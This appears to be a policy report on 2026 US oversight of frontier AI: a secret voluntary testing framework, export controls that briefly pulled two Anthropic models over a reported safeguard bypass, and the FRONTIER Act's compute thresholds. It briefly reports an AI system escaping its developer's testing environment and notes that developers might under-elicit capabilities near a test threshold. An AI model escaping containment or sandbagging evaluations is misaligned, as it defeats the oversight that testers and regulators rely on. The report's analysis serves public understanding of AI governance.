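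Section 3 ends with a clause that rules out mandatory licensing. Agencies cannot treat section 3 as a source of licensing power, but section 5 expressly preserves the powers Congress has already given them, such as BIS's export controls. Section 5 also denies companies any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue on the basis of that clause.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a longer shift from AI safety, such as making systems act on human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. The order leaves a gap, because a model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent help with a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI could test such a model under its own agreements, but a developer without an agreement would have no comparable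 process to follow.

### The framework of August 2026

The order gave the agencies 60 days, which ran out on August 1. On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and some smaller ones. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called the document a draft and wrote that its final status was unclear, so details from that meeting may have changed since.

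Those details come from unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from August 4. According to its sources, a covered frontier model has to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model for up to 30 days. During that time, it would sit in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework.

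The security rules address a reasonable worry that, without strict limits on storage and access, government testing could cause dangerous models to leak. Developers hand over unreleased models, possibly with the safeguards removed, that foreign intelligence services would be eager to steal.

Leaving out open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a test before release is worth more for an open model than for a closed one. The framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. One practical argument for the exclusion is that many strong open models come from Chinese companies, which would be very unlikely to volunteer them to the US government, but American companies release open models too. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia, whose chief executive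 Jensen Huang argues for open models, had staff at the August 4 briefing. Huang had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Neither the briefing nor the meeting proves that Nvidia obtained the exclusion.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, Axios reported. This avoids the trouble the institutes had with their early version of o1, but it means the government sees a model late, when a serious finding would be hardest to act on.

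The White House has not released the text. In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. It asked for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind the scheme, and sued on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) names two White House offices, Treasury and BIS as defendants, but not NIST. If export controls underpin the voluntary scheme, BIS is the part of Commerce most likely to have records about it.

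The first release of documents came within two weeks and ran to 132 pages. Nearly all of the substance was blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides then reached an agreement in September, but the National Cyber Director's office later wrote to Protect Democracy declining to produce key documents, The Information reported. The framework apparently remains unpublished.

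### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, in the weeks between the order and the framework, is the best evidence of how voluntary these arrangements are. The company opened the model to only about 20 companies on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the government had asked for the limited preview and that OpenAI had told the government which partners were taking part. It also wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer networks.

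OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman privately described a tighter arrangement, telling staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. The Information also reported that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office had asked for access to the model.

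CAISI then tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light (Axios, *Scoop*, July 8, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official rejected the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official also pointed to the June 2 order's clause on licensing.

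The official's statement and Altman's reported remark can both be accurate. No law required OpenAI to wait, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company itself called its decision voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. But earlier that month Commerce had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. OpenAI was in the same position, so even a polite request from the government would have been hard to refuse.

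OpenAI may also have had its own reasons for caution. It wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had found bugs in the code behind two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack by itself under the conditions tested. It gave the limits of such tests and the size of the improvement over earlier models as reasons for a phased release. Some of the 13 days might therefore have passed without the government's involvement. But OpenAI said it disliked the process, which suggests that it would have chosen a faster or wider release on its own.

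The thirteen-day delay was modest, and the uncertainty was probably worse for OpenAI than the wait. Nobody had published a standard for the model to meet or a deadline for the government to finish, and OpenAI complained at the time that it was working ahead of any concrete standards.

### What a developer gains, and what it risks by refusing

A developer that takes part learns early whether its model is covered, so it can plan the release. People who know classified methods of attack test the model, which is a service the developer could not buy from a private firm. The developer also has a say in who the trusted partners are, and those partners are potential customers. Most importantly, a model is less likely to be blocked soon after launch if its developer has already shown it to the government and dealt with the government's concerns, although the order does not guarantee this.

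Developers that refuse testing face unwritten risks, the largest of which involves export controls. TechTarget (2026) raised another, doubting that review would be voluntary in practice for companies that hold or are bidding for federal contracts. The order does not link testing to contracts, but a company that sells to several agencies would be wary of annoying them.

The pressure is strongest on the companies with the most capable models, which are also the most useful models to test. So the government may get to test most of the models it wants, even though the scheme is formally voluntary. Google made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before releasing it in July, Forlini reported. But companies cooperate because they fear a power that the government has used once and might not use again. If the administration lost interest, or a court limited what BIS can do, a developer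 could immediately stop cooperating without breaking any law.

Semafor pointed out that a company left out of the briefings could find it hard to decide whether to opt in to a process it had not seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favours large firms because they have read the rules, while most open-source developers were left out of the preview. This is a fair point, but a small company with a weaker model probably has little to fear from a framework that does not cover it. The disadvantage starts when the company catches up and has a few weeks to learn rules its rivals have known since August.

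### More of the process moves to the White House

The framework spreads the review among several officials, and since it was finished the White House has taken on more of the work. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce and a desire to have the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

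On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton is also the administration's AI czar, responsible for coordinating federal work on the technology. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The administration has not publicly given the group a role in testing models, but the group could easily take one on, because Bessent's department jointly leads work on the framework and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

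This may be an improvement for developers, since they would be dealing with people who can make decisions. But it also brings the testers closer to officials who have political reasons to want a particular result. ABC News reports that the center has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if those officials influenced the results.

### The argument over secret criteria

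The administration defends the voluntary process in the order's opening section, where it rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and promises to work with industry so that the best technology reaches defenders quickly. This argument has some merit, because the voluntary scheme took two months to design, whereas a statute might have taken years, and officials can change the scheme as models change.

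The White House has offered less of a case for secrecy. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official gave little reason, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by rules that are both secret and voluntary, Forlini reported.

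There are better reasons to keep the benchmarks themselves secret. Secrecy keeps the questions out of later models' training data. If the threshold were public, a developer could aim just below it, and foreign governments could learn from a public list of attacks which weaknesses worry the United States. These reasons do not apply to the timetable, the list of reviewing offices or the rules on what the government may do with a bad result.

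In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal, Mingyan Liu largely accepts that the tests must be classified but asks who checks them. Liu first objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order is unclear about who sets the threshold, but on any reading the NSA helps write the test and then grades it. A threshold that was too high would let a dangerous model through without review, and one that was too low would tie up harmless models in review.

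Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These are nonprofit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

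The proposal would make the assessors independent of the AI companies, but less independent of the agencies they are meant to check. The Defense Department, which contains the NSA, sponsors most of the laboratories on Liu's list, and the NSA itself sponsors one of them, a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The laboratories would probably catch technical errors, but they seem less likely to tell an important client that its threshold was in the wrong place.

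Liu also criticizes the lack of public criteria for trusted partners. Months of early access to the best hacking model could be very valuable to a bank or a software company, and without criteria a rejected applicant cannot tell whether it was turned down for weak security or for lacking political connections. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel in the lawsuit, made a broader version of this point to Marcus, calling such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption". Liu wants NIST to publish the qualifications, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The administration could do this without Congress, and it would cost little, suit NIST's experience in writing standards, and not reveal any test questions.

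## Export controls used to stop a release

Export controls already give Commerce one compulsory power over frontier models. In June 2026 the department used them to take two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, off the market for 18 days. Congress did not write the export control law with AI models in mind, and Commerce has never published a standard for when it would do so again.

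### How a private letter can restrict a model

Most controls under the Export Control Reform Act work through a public list in BIS's Export Administration Regulations. Every exporter of a listed item has to comply, and writing a new entry can take months.

An is-informed letter is much faster. BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports, and the requirement applies at once. The letter is normally confidential, so competitors and customers may never hear of it. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

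Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the Bureau of Industry and Security's letter to Anthropic. The first is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation about foreign military intelligence. According to the bureau's published text, the second applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be put to military-intelligence use in one of a few listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

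These powers can apply to a release inside the United States because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" to include releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in an office in Texas, the law treats this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. Permanent residents do not count as foreign, but many employees of AI companies are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

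### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both models on June 9. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable, for the general public, had strong ones. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer networks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before the launch and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). If so, taking part in voluntary testing did not prevent the government from using export controls to stop the release about three days after launch.

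The dispute began when the government learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company had seen the technique expose a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

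Secretary Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. He required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, notes that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

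The restriction applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. If it had already verified citizenship when customers signed up, it could have kept selling to Americans, and the letter would have had a much smaller effect.

The order also applied inside Anthropic, where foreign employees lost access while their American colleagues kept it. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order restricted internal use, which most proposals for testing before release do not cover, but it did so by nationality and largely regardless of what people were using the model for.

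Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On June 26, Lutnick partly lifted them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that organisations on an approved list could have access to Mythos again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable in place.

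Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes some sense, because the government could choose who used it, while anyone could sign up for Fable.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists three commitments Anthropic had made: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

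Fable became publicly available again on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for tests. These promises resemble the voluntary arrangements other developers have accepted, except that Commerce has told Anthropic in writing that it may bring back the controls.

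### The earlier control on model weights

The United States had issued export controls on AI models before the letter. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule mainly limited chip exports by country, but it also added to the control list the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

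In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The announcement came almost four months after Trump returned to office, although Rozenshtein writes that he rescinded the rule immediately on returning. Mayer Brown describes what followed as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

Under the rule, a developer might have needed a licence to send a model's weights to a data centre abroad, but a customer in Paris could have used the model over the internet without one. Lutnick's letter restricted that use. So Rozenshtein can fairly call the letter the first export control that Commerce enforced on access to an AI model, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* can fairly call it the first known one on a particular frontier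 model.

Commerce had already used its power over emerging technologies. In 2022, BIS relied on the same section of the Act to control software for designing advanced chips. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before, but may have meant that it had never done so through a private letter.

Dropping the 2025 rule left Commerce with no entry for model weights on its export control list. Officials who wanted to act in June 2026 had to write a new public control or send a letter, and only a letter could take effect the same evening.

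### Whether the letter was lawful

The weakest part of Commerce's case is the assumption that using a model is an export. Fable's users receive answers, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The vote suggests that not everyone agreed BIS already had this power.

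Commerce could answer that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often complained about this practice, called distillation. The essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, published by the Harvard Law Review, argues that this reply is weak. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release of technology, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model one either. This is a good argument about foreigners inside the United States, but it helps less with users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export.

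Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that the exports are the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But this would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and most of what people ask Fable has nothing to do with hacking. To block all answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the company disputed. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter named the models but no particular outputs.

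The geographic scope of the licence requirement is also hard to defend. The military-intelligence rule concerns a few countries, but Lutnick also required a licence for users in Canada and Britain. He could plausibly have argued that a Chinese agency might get access through a front company in an allied country, but he did not explain why that risk called for a worldwide ban.

Another possible defence for Anthropic was the exception for software already widely available to the public, which the Harvard essay calls "a plausible out". The exception seems a poor fit for Fable, because the public could use the model but not copy it or pass it on. It fits open-weight models much better, so export controls would probably do little to restrict one once its developer had published it.

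A company that thinks Commerce has misread the law has fewer remedies than usual. Federal agencies normally have to propose a rule, take public comments and, if someone sues, show a court that they acted reasonably. The US Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* exempts most export-control decisions from both the rulemaking procedure and the usual form of court review. A challenger can probably still argue that Commerce went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, but it is much harder to sue on the ground that the evidence was weak.

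Commerce may also have skipped a step that the Act requires. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether he had followed the interagency consultation and public notice that go with controls on emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because is-informed letters do not go through the same process as licence applications. He may be right about the military-intelligence rule, but his argument does not settle what the emerging-technology section requires.

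No court has answered any of these questions. Anthropic objected publicly but complied. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the Act. It dropped the case once the controls were gone, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. A control that lasts only a few weeks can easily end before a judge rules on it, so Commerce could use the same legal theory again without a court having tested it.

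The First Amendment might further limit Commerce. In the 1990s EFF, a digital-rights group, challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish the principle that code is speech. But the people in those disputes wanted to publish code that others could read. Anthropic was selling access to a service and keeping its code private, and the government would argue that the controls restricted a hacking tool. The First Amendment objection would be stronger if Commerce tried to stop someone from publishing a model's weights.

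A legal challenge would also be stronger if the company could show that officials were punishing it for its views. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also publicly celebrated the export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that a district judge struck down one version of the designation in August, partly on First Amendment grounds, but an appeals court upheld another version, made under a different statute, in September. Neither ruling concerned the export controls, and neither shows that Lutnick was retaliating, but retaliation is difficult to rule out because he did not publish his reasons.

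### What CAISI's tests contributed

When asked at the July hearing whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that work was done elsewhere in Commerce and pointed to CAISI. Kessler also denied that a phone call had prompted the letter, after a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler's account gives CAISI a larger role than Transformer does, which describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president. Both accounts could be partly right, since CAISI may have given facts about the model's hacking ability to officials who then decided on other grounds.

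CAISI's role in bringing the models back is somewhat clearer. Its head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic after the block, and CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its results, so the only public account of them comes from Anthropic, which has a large stake in what they show.

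If Anthropic's account is accurate, Commerce's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified a worldwide ban, which is awkward for the department. Both positions could be right, because safeguards can be strong in general and still have one serious gap. Whether this gap was serious depends on how much the bypass added to the tools hackers already had. Anthropic reported that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the one working attack demonstration in Amazon's report. If Chinese hackers could get the same help from a Chinese model, blocking Fable did little to keep that help from them.

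Amazon's report shows only what its researchers had managed so far. Someone with more time might have achieved more with the same technique, and officials may have had that in mind. CAISI was well placed to find out by trying the technique on harder tasks, with both Fable and rival models. The four House members asked Lutnick for this kind of comparison and for the technical evaluations behind the decision.

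### Speed and unexplained discretion

The government had a reasonable case for acting first. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice when officials believe that foreigners could get dangerous capabilities, because they can settle the technical dispute afterwards. Anthropic could switch its models back on within a day, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. By that standard, 18 days without two new models was acceptable, especially as Anthropic's older models stayed available. The government also got a fix for the bypass and closer cooperation.

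This argument explains why Lutnick sent the letter on a Friday evening without a hearing, but not why he gave so few reasons in the weeks that followed. Commerce could have published a summary the next week that left out anything useful to an attacker. *Lawmakers demand answers* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the government had still given no official explanation by June 18.

Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's last letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. OpenAI and Google cannot tell from it which weaknesses they need to fix. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That probably exaggerates what Commerce intended, but developers cannot be sure without a published standard.

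Secrecy also has drawbacks abroad. The Congressional Research Service notes that the sudden loss of the two models reportedly renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American technology. A foreign hospital or bank can plan around a strict rule more easily than around the chance of another letter.

Some critics doubt that export controls suit software. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that they work only where there are physical chokepoints, as with goods that inspectors can track by serial number. The objection holds for weights that people have downloaded or stolen. It is weaker for a closed model, because people can use one only through servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and the June order took effect within hours.

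Kessler defended the restrictions to Congress as a step toward objective, government-wide standards (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*), but also said that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. The answer suggests that some officials see the uncertainty as useful.

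Commerce could make its power more predictable without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in its temporary category for items not yet on the main list. The same threshold would then apply to every developer. This would not resolve the doubts about remote access, because BIS cannot settle the limits of its own statute. Congress could settle them, and several bills before it would create a separate power to stop a model. Anthropic says it wants the government to have such a power, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

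## Which developers and models new duties would cover

Commerce's June letter named the two models it applied to, but a statute has to describe in advance which companies and models it covers. The FRONTIER Act, which would give Commerce standing authority over frontier developers, does so using one measure of computing power and two financial measures.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

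The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. The draft was 269 pages long, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and also covered schools, layoffs and cybersecurity. Obernolte wanted a federal law that overrides state AI laws and had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan joined him after Anthropic announced Mythos, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. The White House was also a likely obstacle because it had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

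On July 23 the two sponsors, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, introduced the frontier AI provisions as a separate bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), one of those four, Erin Houchin of Indiana, pointed out that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

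The draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST, made it the regulator and authorised $100 million a year for it. The bill instead creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive developers' reports and license auditors. It does not mention CAISI, and the only funding it provides is a registration fee. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, which the heads of NIST and BIS, also under secretaries, need. The Secretary could therefore fill the post quickly, but its holder would have little independence.

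The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and neither had acted on it by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That month Trahan and nine colleagues urged House leaders to take up AI legislation at once (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. As of December 2026 the bill is not law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

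### Three tiers of developer

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would sort developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier would have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
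| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an auditor every year; register with Commerce |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed independent verification organization |

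The dollar amounts are totals for the previous 36 months, so $5 billion in revenue averages about $1.7 billion a year. A company would have to recalculate its totals every month. Spending includes training, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for them.

The bill's lowest tier has no revenue test. The June draft had one, set at $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with state laws. Under the draft, a well-funded startup with no revenue could therefore have trained a frontier model without any duties. The bill covers such a company as soon as it starts training.

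It still treats that startup too lightly. The upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion of investors' money and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no framework and no audit. A lack of sales doesn't make a developer's model any safer. If anything, a company that keeps its best model for its own use deserves more attention, because outsiders cannot examine the model. The sponsors could fix this by making high spending enough to place a developer in the upper tiers.

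A company has to add its affiliates' money to its own. This rule is meant to stop a rich parent company from putting its AI work in a small subsidiary, but the definition of "affiliate" mentions only companies linked through an intermediary. Read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. That looks like a drafting mistake, but if a court applied the definition as written, a parent could use such a subsidiary to avoid the rule.

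The definitions are not limited to American companies, so a Chinese developer that sells access to its models in the United States would probably count as a frontier developer. Commerce might have trouble collecting a fine from it, however.

### Counting to 10^26

An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Developers estimate the total for a training run with a simple rule:

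training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token of training text, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. Many current models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those parameters are counted.

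Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25.

A first training run of 9.6 × 10^25 operations is 4% below the bill's line of 10^26, so the developer has no duties yet. Developers usually then train the model further, by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts. The bill counts both. If this later training takes 5 × 10^24 operations, the total becomes 1.01 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. If the bill left out later training, a developer could stay under the line by doing more of the training at that stage.

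Computing is harder to count for reinforcement learning than for ordinary training because the model also generates attempts, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Including them raises the count from six operations to eight. The bill refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which probably includes the attempts, but a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to argue that it doesn't. The factor of six is also an approximation, so a developer within a few per cent of the threshold would need to measure the computing it actually used.

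### Why use computing power, and what it misses

Lawmakers want to cover dangerous models, and they use the computing power used in training as a proxy for danger because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Computing power on this scale is expensive, so a threshold based on it exempts nearly all small companies. A developer also knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Biden's 2023 executive order used the same threshold of 10^26 operations for its reporting duty, and no publicly known model had reached it at the time.

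The threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, an eighth of the threshold. Its developer could release it without publishing a report or telling Commerce about incidents, although the model would be as dangerous as one the bill would cover today. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, and the bill does not clearly count the computing used to train the large model toward the small one's total.

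A model can also do better when its user uses more computing power to run it, as tests of o1 showed in 2024. That computing does not count towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, which covers only training.

The bill also excludes specialised models, because it covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. A model trained only on DNA sequences would fall outside it, whatever its capabilities. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold.

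The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the computing and money thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and decide whether "an increase is warranted", based on factors including improvements in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower the computing threshold, which only Congress could do.

One argument for the restriction is that it assures small companies that an official can't suddenly extend the law to them. Raising the threshold will also make sense at some point, because cheaper chips will let more companies train ordinary models with over 10^26 operations, and paperwork about those models would waste time. But a single number can't distinguish ordinary models from efficient and dangerous ones. If Commerce raised the threshold to 10^27 to exempt the ordinary models, it would also exempt the dangerous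 ones, and it could not reverse the increase.

The June draft was more flexible on this point because it would have required CAISI's director, from 2028, to recommend each year whether key definitions needed updating. California's law has a similar requirement. The bill would be safer if it let the Under Secretary lower the threshold after public comment, or designate a particular model that falls below it when tests show a serious danger.

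### Defining models by what they can do

The alternative to a computing threshold is to test models directly for dangerous abilities. Executive Order 14409 does this for hacking, using a classified threshold. A capability test can cover efficient models that a computing threshold would miss, and exempt large models that lack dangerous abilities.

But if the law defines covered models by capability, someone has to test a model to learn whether the law requires a test. The developer may not know until training is nearly over, which is late to start building safeguards or hiring auditors. A company could also become subject to legal duties without changing its model, since scores can shift between rounds of testing, as Claude's did in late 2024. A developer whose model scores near the threshold would have an incentive to put less effort into drawing out the model's abilities.

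Computing power seems the better first filter because it is easy to check and hard to dispute. Test results are better for deciding how much caution a particular model needs. The bill partly combines the two by requiring large developers to set risk thresholds in their frameworks and assess whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and they don't affect whether the law covers the company. The bill would still miss a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations unless it set a lower threshold or included a power to designate models.

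### Internal use, modified models and open weights

A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, even if it never releases the model. This matters because a developer's most capable model is often one that only its staff can use. The bill's incident reports, audits of the largest companies and emergency orders all cover internal use. But a developer has to report on each new model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. A company in the lowest tier that used its model only internally would have to report serious incidents but would have almost no other duties.

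Giving a model to outside testers isn't deployment, so a developer would not trigger the reporting duty by letting CAISI or METR examine it. A limited release for practical use generally would count as deployment. One example is the release of Mythos to partners who used it to defend their networks, not mainly to evaluate it.

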